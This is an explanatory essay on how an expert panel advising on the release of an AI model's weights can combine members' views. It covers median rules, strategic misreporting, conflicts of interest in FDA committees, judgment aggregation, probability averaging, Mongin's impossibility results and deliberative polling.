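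If the panel uses the median, no expert can gain by misreporting, as long as each wants the panel's figure to be as close as possible to their true view. The experts at 20% and 30% would like a higher figure, but they are already above the median, so raising their answers does not change it. They can shift it only by answering below 5%, which would lower it. Similarly, the two lowest experts would like a lower figure but can only raise it. The expert in the middle already has the figure they want.

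Hervé Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask each person only for their favourite point on a line, when everyone's preferences are single-peaked. He showed that if such a rule treats all members alike, never chooses a point when everyone would prefer another, and gives nobody a reason to misreport, it must choose the median of the members' answers and some fixed extra ballots. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, call these extra ballots "phantom voters".

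A panel can decide in advance how cautious to be by adding phantom ballots, which are fixed estimates counted alongside the experts' own when taking the median. Five experts need four phantom ballots. If two are set at 0% and two at 100%, the result is the ordinary median of the experts' estimates, 5%. If one is set at 0% and three at 100%, the result is the second-highest estimate, 20%. In both cases, an expert who wants the result near their own figure gains nothing by exaggerating.

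When the options are policies, the same method takes each member's favourite and finds the median along the shared order. In the order OPEN, HOSTED, VETTED, the example panel's median favourite is HOSTED. But the cyber-defence group ranks OPEN first, VETTED second and HOSTED last. If 11 of its members claim that VETTED is their favourite, the median moves to VETTED, and the group gets its second choice instead of its last.

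### Why medians fail when several risks matter

Suppose five experts each score two harms, misuse and concentrated power, from 0 to 10, and the developer will publish the weights if misuse has the lower median score.

| Harm | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dana | Eli | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Concentrated power | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The medians favour publishing, but Chen thinks misuse is the greater harm and opposes publishing. Chen scores misuse at 10 instead of an honest 5, which raises the median for misuse to 7 and stops the release. If the developer had asked about misuse alone and everyone had accepted the same threshold for publishing, Chen could not have gained by misreporting. With two harms, Chen cares more about which median is higher than about whether either is accurate.

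This problem has no general solution. Zhou (1991) proved in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods* that once a decision has more than one dimension, any rule that gives nobody a reason to misreport makes one person a dictator. The proof allows any continuous and convex preferences, roughly those that change smoothly and favour compromises over extremes. Assuming more about what people want can avoid this result. Chatterji and Zeng (2023) explain in *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models* that a panel can settle each issue separately with a rule that resists misreporting if preferences are separable, meaning that what a member wants on one issue doesn't depend on how the others turn out.

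Release decisions often break that condition. An expert might want the developer to publish the weights after giving defenders six months' early access, but prefer not publishing at all to publishing without it. Suppose the panel votes separately on publication and early access, and the expert expects early access to lose and the other members to split evenly on publication. An honest vote for publication would then lead to publication without early access, so the expert votes no. A panel can avoid this case by voting on complete packages, but with three or more packages the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

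### Conflicts of interest

An expert can also steer the median by misreporting when they want a result that differs from what they believe. Suppose the expert who believes 5% works for a company that sells access to closed models and wants open ones to look dangerous. This expert can raise the median from 5% to 20% by answering 25%. Someone whose employer profits from open weights could lower it in the same way.

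Many of the people who know frontier systems best work for companies with a commercial stake in the dispute or have received money from them, so a panel on open weights will find it hard to avoid members with such ties. Evidence about how much these ties matter comes mainly from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve new drugs, and researchers have compared those votes with the members' declared interests.

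Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members with no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting in the company's favour, these ratios would correspond to chances of about 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no detectable bias. The Milbank Memorial Fund's summary of the research, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), reports that members who had received honoraria from both the company and its competitors were less likely to favour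 the company than members with no ties.

These figures do not show that anyone misreported their views. A company may choose advisers who already like its products, and a member with ties may sincerely believe the drug works. Other research has also found more mixed results. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports a weak positive relation between conflicts and votes for approval using the FDA's own narrow measure of conflicts, and a negative one using a broader measure. It finds stronger evidence that members' expertise affects their votes. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest*, examined 476 votes on the FDA committee that reviews drugs for digestive diseases and found no association between ties and votes. But only 33 of those votes involved a tie to the drug's maker, and the plausible range for the odds ratio was 0.56 to 2.39,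 which includes Pham-Kanter's 1.49.

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, also found mixed evidence on members' votes. The pattern was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings, where those with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Companies sometimes pay for supporters to attend, so much of this effect probably comes from who attends. A release panel that hears outside witnesses should therefore ask who paid for them to attend.

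Experts can also be tied to a company through an organisation it funds. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines the members who represent patients and the public on FDA committees. At 38% of 234 meetings, at least one of them was active in an advocacy group that drug companies helped to fund, and at 11% the funders included the maker of the drug under review. The representatives often did not disclose these links at the meeting. An AI panel could have the same problem if a member came from a charity or university centre that relies on a developer's donations.

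### Remedies and their costs

A median is easy to compute and protects against a lone exaggerator, but it discards information. In the cyberattack example, the median would be 5% whether the two highest experts answered 6% or 100%, even if they were the only ones who had worked in hospital security. A trimmed mean keeps more information by dropping the highest and lowest answers and averaging the rest, which gives 9.3% for the five honest estimates. If one expert changes 30% to 80%, the trimmed mean stays the same. But if the expert who believes 20% also answers 80%, it rises to 29.3%, so the panel must trim at least as many answers from each end as it expects exaggerators at that end.

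Disclosing panel members' interests takes little effort and lets readers judge for themselves, but it doesn't change anyone's vote. On a small anonymous panel, a detailed list of interests may also reveal who gave which answer. The organiser can reduce that risk by publishing two totals, one for the whole panel and one without the members who declared a stake.

Recusal, which keeps a conflicted member out of the decision, removes expertise along with the conflict. The FDA can waive its rules when it needs a particular member's knowledge. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes 17 meetings of committees that review opioids. The FDA invited members 496 times, and members missed meetings because of recusal 15 times. The agency granted one waiver for a financial conflict and seven exceptions for members who might merely appear partial. Pham-Kanter's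 results suggest that a panel should worry most about ties to a single company.

Whoever decides what counts as a conflict of interest can also steer the result. If the organiser of the example panel excluded three members of the equal-access group, VETTED would win the Borda count by 105 points to 104. The panel should publish its criteria for conflicts before it collects any rankings. GAO found that in 2019 the FDA had withdrawn its public guidance on judging members' financial conflicts, and that it still had not replaced it more than 13 years after a law required it to issue such guidance.

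Even good rules fail if officials can avoid the committee. In a 2025 Harvard Gazette interview, *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings*, a researcher said the current administration had cancelled nearly all the FDA meetings and instead convened ad hoc panels with apparent intellectual conflicts of interest. An intellectual conflict is a commitment to a position, such as that of someone who has campaigned for open models for years, and financial disclosure forms do not reveal it.

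Asking experts to publish their reasons makes some false answers harder to give. A misuse expert who ranks HOSTED last would have to explain why monitored access is worse than handing the weights to everyone. The expert could invent an argument about monopoly, but the organiser could compare it with that expert's other answers. But writing and checking reasons for 100 rankings takes a lot of time. If the panel also publishes names, employees may give the answer their employer wants.

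Scoring gives experts a reason to be honest about forecasts that will be checked against events, such as whether another developer will publish an equally capable model within six months. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who believes the chance is 30% and says so expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Saying 80% raises the expected penalty to 0.46. But the panel has to wait for the outcomes, and an expert who cares enough about the release decision may accept a bad score. An expert could also forecast rivals' releases honestly and still exaggerate the chance of a pandemic, since that forecast probably can't be checked before the developer has to decide.

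## What if experts agree on the advice but not on the reasons?

A developer could give its panel a standard to apply instead of a list of options to rank. Suppose the standard is to publish the weights only if the added misuse risk is small and the benefits are large. Three experts who accept this standard and apply it correctly can still leave the panel contradicting itself:

| Expert | Is the added misuse risk small? | Are the benefits large? | Should the developer publish? |
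|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grace | Yes | No | No |
| Hugo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this pattern in 1986. They were thinking of courts where judges must decide both whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to 1922 and 1952. The general problem is called the *discursive dilemma* because it can affect any group that must give reasons for its decisions.

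The example panel of 100 could easily face this problem. Suppose the misuse group agrees that the benefits are large but denies that the risk is small. The equal-access group thinks the risk is small but sees little benefit in weights that few clinics can run. The cyber-defence group thinks both conditions are met. Then 60 members think the risk is small, 65 think the benefits are large, and only 25 think the model meets the standard.

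### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

In premise-based voting, the panel votes on each condition and derives its advice from the results. In conclusion-based voting, members work out their own answers and vote only on whether to publish. The example panel would recommend publication under premise-based voting but oppose it 75 to 25 under conclusion-based voting.

Premise-based voting can even produce a result that every voter opposes. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can all bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so if they vote on the conditions separately, they buy the guard.

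Conclusion-based voting avoids this but leaves the group without collective reasons, as *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) points out. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) says that a verdict alone may be enough in law, but not for groups that need answers to all the connected questions. A developer told only "don't publish" can't tell whether it should improve the model's safeguards or find more people who would benefit.

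The choice of procedure can also make approval easier or harder. When a standard requires two conditions, any model that passes a conclusion-based vote also passes a premise-based one, as *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) notes, but not the other way round. If either condition is enough, the conclusion-based vote is the easier one to pass. Suppose the developer may publish if the risk is small or if an equivalent model is already public. One expert accepts only the first condition, another only the second, and a third neither. Each condition loses by two votes to one, yet two of the three experts conclude that the developer may publish.

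Premise-based voting also gives members a reason to misreport their views. If 11 members of the equal-access group falsely deny that the risk is small, support for that condition falls from 60 to 49 and the panel no longer recommends publication. In a direct vote on publication, they could vote no without misreporting anything.

A panel that must justify its advice under a standard fixed in advance has good reason to vote on the premises. It should also publish the direct vote on the conclusion, because a developer ought to know that three-quarters of the panel think the model fails. Members may also disagree about what counts as a premise, since, as List and Pettit observe, one person's conclusion may be another's premise. For example, an expert who is certain that releasing the weights would be a mistake may take that as a reason to doubt that the risk is small.

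### List and Pettit's theorem

Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved a counterpart to Arrow's theorem for yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions. No procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are rational.
- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all propositions alike, so two propositions with the same supporters always get the same collective answer.
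- The group's judgments are complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them. Complete means that the group accepts either a proposition or its negation.

If the procedure treats members and propositions alike, its answer for Farid, Grace and Hugo can depend only on how many of them accept a proposition. Three propositions have two supporters each: the risk is small, the benefits are large, and the model fails the standard. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts all three and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, the group does not accept that the model fails, so it must accept that the model passes. Passing implies that the risk is small, but the group cannot accept that with only two supporters.

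A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. Premise-based voting gives up equal treatment of propositions. Letting a chair decide whenever the results conflict gives up equal treatment of members. The group can also require more than a simple majority, which can leave some questions open. With three connected questions, a threshold of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency. The example panel would then declare that the model fails the standard, with 75 votes, but take no position on the risk or the benefits, because neither side has 67 votes on either question.

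Majority voting also works if the members can be arranged from left to right so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority's judgments then match those of the person in the middle, who is consistent. This condition resembles the single-peaked preferences that prevent majority cycles, except that it orders the members instead of the options.

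### Two ways to average probabilities

Yes-or-no answers hide how sure people are, so a panel may prefer to ask for probabilities. It then has to choose how to combine them. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster after release at 1% and another puts it at 30%. The arithmetic mean is 15.5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

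√(1/99 × 30/70) ≈ 0.066, which is a probability of 0.066 / 1.066 ≈ 6.2%

The choice of average can change the advice. If a release brings 12 units of benefit and a disaster would do 100 units of harm, publishing is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below 12%. The arithmetic mean is above 12% and the geometric mean of odds is below it, so publishing is worthwhile only if we use the geometric mean.

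The arithmetic mean is right when one of the experts is correct and nobody knows which. If the two rely on rival theories of how attackers work, for example, and each theory has a 50% chance of being true, the overall chance of disaster is 15.5%, halfway between 1% and 30%. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a similar case, in which someone who knows nothing about the subject hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another.

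The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when each expert has part of the evidence and the panel expects to learn more. Suppose a new test result multiplies everyone's odds of disaster by ten. The two experts move to 9.2% and 81.1%, which have an arithmetic mean of 45.1%. If the panel had instead averaged first and then applied the test result to its 15.5%, it would have reached 64.7%. The geometric mean of odds gives 39.7% in either order. More generally, Dietrich (2021) proved in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a group must average its members' values arithmetically and their beliefs geometrically if it is to maximise expected value and update its beliefs correctly, while meeting mild conditions of unanimity and continuity.

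Geometric averaging also makes better use of separate clues. Suppose two investigators are trying to work out which of three suspects committed a break-in. One has ruled out the first suspect, the other has ruled out the second, and each thinks the remaining two are equally likely. Geometric averaging gives the third suspect a probability of 100%, while arithmetic averaging still gives the first two 25% each. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) calls this failure of arithmetic averaging "complementary ignorance". However, if a single expert mistakenly answers 0%, the group's geometric mean is also zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

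Neither method can recover evidence that experts keep to themselves. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) shows this with an urn. Say one ball in ten is white. Two experts each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. An expert who drew a white ball answers 10%, because the total is even only if the other expert drew one too. If both answer 10%, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two and the true chance is 100%. Any average of their answers is still 10%. The experts would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers, which is a good reason to have them exchange evidence before anyone averages their estimates.

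### Unanimous advice that the averages contradict

Two experts, Ines and Jonas, both value a release at 12 units. They disagree about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, but they agree that the developer should publish.

| | Chance of disaster | Cost of disaster | Expected loss | Value of release minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10% | 100 | 10 | +2 |
| Jonas | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | +2 |
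| Averages | 5.5% | 550 | 30.25 | −18.25 |

An organiser who averages the chances and the costs separately will advise against a release that both experts recommend. Multiplying the two averages gives an expected loss of 30.25, which is the average across four combinations of chance and cost. Two are the experts' own, each with an expected loss of 10. Jonas's chance with Ines's cost gives 1, and Ines's chance with Jonas's cost gives 100. That last combination accounts for most of the 30.25, but neither expert believes it. Using the geometric mean of odds for the chances lowers the expected loss to 17.8, which is still more than the release is worth.

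This is a case of *spurious unanimity*, in which people agree on a choice for contradictory reasons. Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want their old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. The others want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without changing it. Everyone favours the bridge, but the two groups hold opposite values and opposite beliefs about its effects.

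Experts on open weights could agree in the same way. In a simplified version, publishing will either spread power over AI or concentrate it, and withholding will have the opposite effect. One expert thinks there is an 80% chance that publishing will spread power, and values that outcome at 10 and concentration at 0. Another thinks the chance is 20%, and values concentration in a few responsible companies at 10 and the spread of power at 0. The advantage each sees in publishing is the difference in chances multiplied by the difference in values:

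- (0.8 − 0.2) × (10 − 0) = 6
- (0.2 − 0.8) × (0 − 10) = 6

The two disagreements cancel out, so both experts recommend publishing equally strongly. If an organiser averages their beliefs and values, each outcome has a 50% chance and a value of 5, which leaves no reason to publish.

A panel can even agree on its voting rule for contradictory reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of a proposal all accept a two-thirds rule because each side believes it has more than two-thirds of the votes.

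### The theorems behind the conflict

Arrow's condition about unanimous preferences, which economists call the Pareto principle, requires a group to prefer one option to another if all its members do. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values, and that adopt any belief all members share. It proves that such procedures can satisfy the Pareto principle only if they take the group's beliefs from a single member.

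*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) studies one group with fixed preferences rather than procedures for many possible groups. If members' beliefs and values differ enough, the group can satisfy a weak version of the Pareto principle only by letting one member dictate. In that case, even letting one member dictate cannot satisfy the stronger version, which also requires the group to prefer an option when at least one member prefers it and nobody objects.

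Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* applies the result to an adviser who summarises a panel's views. If there are exactly two experts, and their beliefs differ and their values are not just rescaled versions of each other, the adviser must take both beliefs and values from one of them. With three or more experts, a compromise can exist if their views are related in particular ways.

A short derivation for two experts shows why. Let *p* be the probability someone gives an event, and *u* the value they give an outcome, measured from a baseline that everyone scores as zero. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that a group that follows the Pareto principle has to score options by a weighted sum of its members' scores. If the group's own figures are *p*₀ and *u*₀ and the weights are *a*₁ and *a*₂, an outcome that is certain to happen has the score

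*u*₀ = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂

An outcome that happens only if the event does has the score

*p*₀*u*₀ = *a*₁*p*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*p*₂*u*₂

Multiplying the first equation by *p*₀ and subtracting the second gives

*a*₁(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*u*₁ + *a*₂(*p*₀ − *p*₂)*u*₂ = 0

This must be true for every outcome. If the experts' values are not proportional to each other, both terms must be zero. The group's probability cannot equal both *p*₁ and *p*₂ if they differ, so one expert's weight must be zero.

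Mongin also tried letting the value of an outcome depend on the circumstances in which it occurs. In the most permissive version, the conflict disappears, but we can no longer infer the group's probabilities from its preferences. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that the conflict also arises for a broader class of preferences, which let the group take account of members' beliefs more flexibly.

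### Should unanimous advice bind the group?

One answer is that an organiser should not overrule experts who all agree. To overrule Ines and Jonas, the organiser would be relying on an estimate that neither of them holds, a 5.5% chance of losing 550. Publishing produces a gain of 2 if either Ines or Jonas is right about both numbers. Following unanimous advice also takes less skill. Mongin describes an insurer who doesn't know how to obtain probabilities from experts but can still ask them which policy they would sell.

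Mongin answers that a preference isn't a reason by itself. An observer who relies on the experts has to rely on their reasons, and when these conflict, the observer has no basis for choosing between them. So the agreement isn't binding, but Mongin doesn't conclude that the observer should do the opposite. The averages for Ines and Jonas therefore don't prove that publishing is wrong. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) gives another reason for caution. If some experts are certain that one event will happen and others are certain that a different one will, their conflict casts doubt on all of them, even when their beliefs imply the same expected value. A decision-maker might then reasonably choose a safe option that none of the experts prefers.

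The expected loss depends on whether Ines and Jonas have the same disaster in mind. If they do, Ines may be right about its chance and Jonas about the size of the loss, in which case the expected loss is 100. But Ines may be thinking of a cyberattack and Jonas of a pandemic, and each may have overlooked the other's concern. If both dangers are real, the total expected loss is 20. That is more than the release is worth, so both experts should change their advice once they talk to each other.

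It also matters whether the experts disagree about facts or values. Mongin argues that people may have the final say about their own values, but that others should always be able to challenge their factual claims. Mongin therefore prefers, with considerable reservations, to combine beliefs and values separately and apply the Pareto principle only to values. One reservation is that values often depend on facts. Jonas, for example, may have arrived at the figure of 1,000 by assuming that a vaccine would take years.

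The case against treating unanimous advice as binding is stronger for a release panel than for people deciding about their own affairs. A developer consults experts for what they know, and most of the people who would suffer from a cyberattack are not on the panel. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic legitimacy, under which citizens' unanimous decisions may deserve respect whatever their reasons, but an advisory panel has no democratic mandate.

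### When some members reserve judgment

Experts sometimes decline to say which option is better, and the ordinary Pareto principle then gives no guidance. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) propose adding the principle that if no member of a group thinks one option is at least as good as another, the group should not think so either.

Suppose everyone knows that a release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and values its benefits at 12. One expert puts the harm from a disaster at 1,500, so the expected loss is 15 and the expert opposes release. A second expert is unsure how bad the disaster would be and considers any figure from 500 to 2,000 reasonable. The expected loss is then between 5 and 20, so this expert reserves judgment. Neither expert thinks that releasing the model is at least as good as withholding it, so under the new principle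 the group can't think so either. It may prefer to withhold the model or reserve judgment.

Kurata and Nakamura prove what this requires, assuming that everyone agrees on how to rank at least one pair of outcomes. For every combination of values that the members consider reasonable, the group's own values must include at least one weighted sum of that combination. In the example, the group could not consider only the combination of 1,500 and 500. With equal weights, it would put the cost at 1,000 and the expected loss at 10, and would favour a release that neither expert supports.

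This result applies only when the probabilities are known and members are unsure of their own values. It does not cover disagreement about how likely a disaster is, which is common on release panels. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, had already found that the same principle does not work when the probabilities are uncertain.

In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo. The reform gives Ann 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other, and gives Bob the reverse. Both think the chance of Ann's good state could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Ann can't say the status quo is at least as good, because at 80% she expects to gain 10 from the reform. Bob can't say so either, because he expects the same gain at 20%. The principle therefore forbids the group to favour the status quo. Yet their average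 result from the reform is −20 in both states. Ann and Bob agree only because they rely on different probabilities from the same range.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that if members' values are diverse enough, a group that respects their agreement on advice must either give weight only to the values of members who share exactly the same probability or let a single member's values decide. A weaker principle avoids this result by applying only to choices between options on which members' values do not conflict.

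### Likelihood and severity scores

Many organisations rank risks by multiplying likelihood by impact, an approach that Saeri and colleagues trace to the risk-management standard ISO 31000. If panels collect the two scores separately and publish only the averages, panels with very different views can look identical.

| Members' estimates | Average chance | Average cost | Product of the averages | Average of members' own expected losses | Members who favour release |
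|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of 100; 1% of 1,000 | 5.5% | 550 | 30.25 | 10 | Both |
| 10% of 1,000; 1% of 100 | 5.5% | 550 | 30.25 | 50.5 | One |

Multiplying the average probability by the average loss overstates the members' average expected loss when those who give high probabilities tend to give low losses, and understates it when they tend to give high ones. The averages don't show which is the case, so the panel has to keep each member's two scores together.

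The panel could then calculate each member's expected loss and average the results. If members score everything in the same units, this always preserves unanimous advice, even when the agreement is spurious. By Mongin's theorem, however, no single set of probabilities and costs will generally explain all of the panel's advice. A panel should therefore calculate the loss both ways. If the two figures fall on opposite sides of the value of the release, as they do for Ines and Jonas, the organiser should find out why before recommending anything.

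Saeri and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their survey by asking experts for a separate probability for each level of severity. But they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different routes to the same level, or concentrated on the kinds of harm that are easiest to quantify. They also warn that harms at the same level may not be equally bad, since a lasting authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million used as the threshold for catastrophe. A release panel can reduce this confusion by asking its members to describe a specific disaster before they estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

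## Does structured discussion make divided views easier to combine?

Voting rules take the members' rankings as they are, but discussion can change them. If members could agree on what divides them, their rankings might fit a single order, and majority voting would then work even without unanimity. Most of the evidence for this comes from polls of the public. There is less evidence on experts, and it is less encouraging.

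### How a deliberative poll works

A *deliberative poll* estimates what people would think if they knew more and had talked it over, whereas an ordinary poll records what they think now. The political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues developed the method in the 1990s. Organisers survey a random sample of the public before and after balanced briefing, small-group discussion and questions to experts.

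Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, describe a poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. The organisers first telephoned a random sample of 1,032 people and asked them to rank the options on two local issues: how much passenger service the airport should offer, and whether towns should share the property taxes from new businesses. They invited these people to a weekend of discussion and sent a briefing with the main arguments for and against each option to those who accepted. Of those invited, 133 came, and each received $200.

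The organisers randomly assigned the participants to sixteen discussion groups. Trained moderators kept the talk civil and relevant and made sure that every argument in the briefing was discussed, but did not push for agreement. Participants then put the groups' questions to panels of experts and advocates who disagreed with one another. At the end, everyone filled in the original questionnaire again, but they never voted as a group.

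The New Haven poll also included an experiment. Half the groups discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first, and everyone also answered the questionnaire at the midpoint. Comparing the two sets of groups at that point separates the effect of formal discussion from the effect of reading the briefing or talking at home. Formal discussion accounted for much of the change on one issue but not on the other. Farrar and colleagues suggest that it matters more when the public has paid little attention to an issue.

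A random sample can represent a population, so the result estimates what the whole public would think after a similar weekend. The estimate is imperfect because only 13% of the people interviewed in New Haven attended, and they were somewhat better educated than the rest. An expert panel represents only its own members, because nobody has a complete list of experts on open weights to sample from, and an organiser may deliberately choose specialists with different concerns. Experts also know more than any briefing could tell them, and many have already published their opinions or work for firms with a stake in the answer. Someone who has campaigned for open models will find it harder to change sides without embarrassment than someone who has never thought much about property taxes.

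### Agreeing on what the question is about

*Meta-agreement* is agreement on the dimension along which the options differ, without agreement on the answer. The political theorist David Miller argued in 1992 that discussion could bring people's preferences into a shared structure, and John Dryzek and Christian List developed the argument in 2003. List's *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (2017) reviews the debate and divides the process into three steps. People first identify a common dimension, then agree on where the options lie along it, and finally form single-peaked preferences on it.

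List and colleagues give the example of a group choosing between coal, natural gas and wind power. Its members may come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, with coal the cheapest and dirtiest, wind the most expensive and cleanest, and gas in between. Someone who cares most about the environment then ranks wind first, gas second and coal last, and someone who cares most about cost ranks them in reverse. The two rankings are opposites, but both fit the same order from coal to gas to wind.

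On the example panel, the common dimension could be how much control the developer should keep. The order from least to most control would then be OPEN, HOSTED, VETTED, and a member who wants as little control as possible would rank HOSTED second. The cyber-defence group ranks HOSTED last because its members are also thinking about the filters.

List and colleagues define *S* as the largest share of members whose rankings fit one order. On the example panel, *S* is 0.75. If the prospect of quick exemptions from the filters led 16 cyber-defence members to move HOSTED above VETTED, *S* would rise to 0.91 and HOSTED would become the Condorcet winner. If only ten of them moved, *S* would rise to 0.85, but VETTED would still beat HOSTED by 55 votes to 45 and the cycle would remain.

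List and colleagues found that, in a million randomly generated sets of rankings of three options, a Condorcet winner was more likely when *S* was higher. But a high *S* doesn't guarantee one. If the misuse and equal-access groups had 49 members each and the cyber-defence group had two, *S* would be 0.98 and the panel would still have the same cycle.

List points out that a panel can be deeply divided even with a perfect score of 1. In a panel of 100, for example, 49 members might rank OPEN first, 49 might rank VETTED first, and both groups might rank HOSTED second. With the other two members' support, HOSTED would beat each alternative by 51 votes to 49, although only those two rank it first. HOSTED may be a good compromise, but a panel that recommended it should also publish its members' first choices.

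People can also end up with orderly rankings without understanding the issue better, for example by copying the ranking of a leader they trust. On an expert panel, junior members might adopt a famous colleague's view, and *S* would rise just as it would if they had learned something.

### Results from thirteen issues

List and colleagues calculated *S* before and after nine deliberative polls on thirteen issues. Six polls were about electricity supply in Texas. The others were about the two New Haven issues, the future of the British monarchy, and whether Australia should become a republic. On average, *S* rose by 0.101.

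The effect depended on how much attention the public had already paid to the issue, which List and colleagues call its salience. For ten of the issues, they could also divide participants into two groups by how many factual questions each person answered correctly at the end. The last two columns cover only those ten issues.

| Salience | Issues | Average *S* before | Average change | Change among better informed | Change among less informed |
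|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 | +0.081 | −0.106 |
| All | 13 | 0.506 | +0.101 | +0.147 | +0.052 |

The larger gains among better-informed participants suggest that people were learning and not just copying. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because the people who knew most at the end may have differed from the others in education or interest. But the New Haven experiment supports the same interpretation. On tax sharing, *S* rose from 0.515 to 0.803, the largest increase. For each half of the participants, most or all of the rise came in the period when they discussed it.

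The salience result is harder to interpret because the three high-salience issues were also the only ones with three options. With three options, *S* cannot fall below two-thirds unless people rank options as tied, but with four it can fall to one-third, so *S* had less room to rise on the high-salience issues. List and colleagues allowed for this by measuring how far *S* had moved from its minimum towards 1. The pattern stayed the same, with average changes of +0.212, +0.149 and −0.014.

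Participants did not generally move towards agreement on the answer. List and colleagues measured agreement by squaring each option's share of first choices and adding up the squares, which gives 1 if everyone has the same favourite. This index rose on only four issues and fell by 0.046 on average. In one Texas poll, people disagreed more about what to do, but their disagreement had a clearer structure. The most popular option's share of first choices dropped from 72% to 35%, while *S* rose from 0.374 to 0.496.

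All thirteen issues already had a Condorcet winner before the discussion, so the study contains no case of discussion breaking a majority cycle. It shows that discussion can move rankings in a direction that makes cycles less likely, but the claim that discussion can break a cycle is an inference from theory. Discussion changed the winning option on eight of the issues, so a panel that talks before it votes may well give different advice from one that doesn't.

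### Experts who have argued for years

The issue is highly salient for experts on open weights, many of whom have debated it in public since long before GLM-5.3. The closest cases in the study are therefore the three issues where *S* barely moved, which are also the only ones with as many options as the example panel. The average starting value of *S* on those issues was 0.751, almost the same as the panel's 0.75. The panel's *S* would have to rise by 0.16 for HOSTED to become the Condorcet winner through changes in the cyber-defence group's rankings. The largest rise on the three issues was 0.038, or 0.089 among the better-informed participants.

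People with settled opinions can still change their minds. Before the Australian poll, 21% of participants preferred a republic whose parliament would appoint the president, and afterwards 64% did. But *S* fell from 0.828 to 0.776. The order of options that fitted most people's rankings had a directly elected president in the middle at first and an appointed one by the end. After a weekend of discussion, some participants had apparently switched to the new order while others still held rankings that fitted the old one.

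Riker, who doubted that majority rule meant much, accepted that a shared view of the political dimension would prevent cycles, but expected one only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that salience and importance are different. An important question may have received hardly any attention. Experts have argued at length about whether open models are dangerous, but few will have discussed how quickly this developer could exempt a hospital's security team from its filters. An organiser with two days would probably gain more from having experts discuss the second question, which could also break the cycle in the example.

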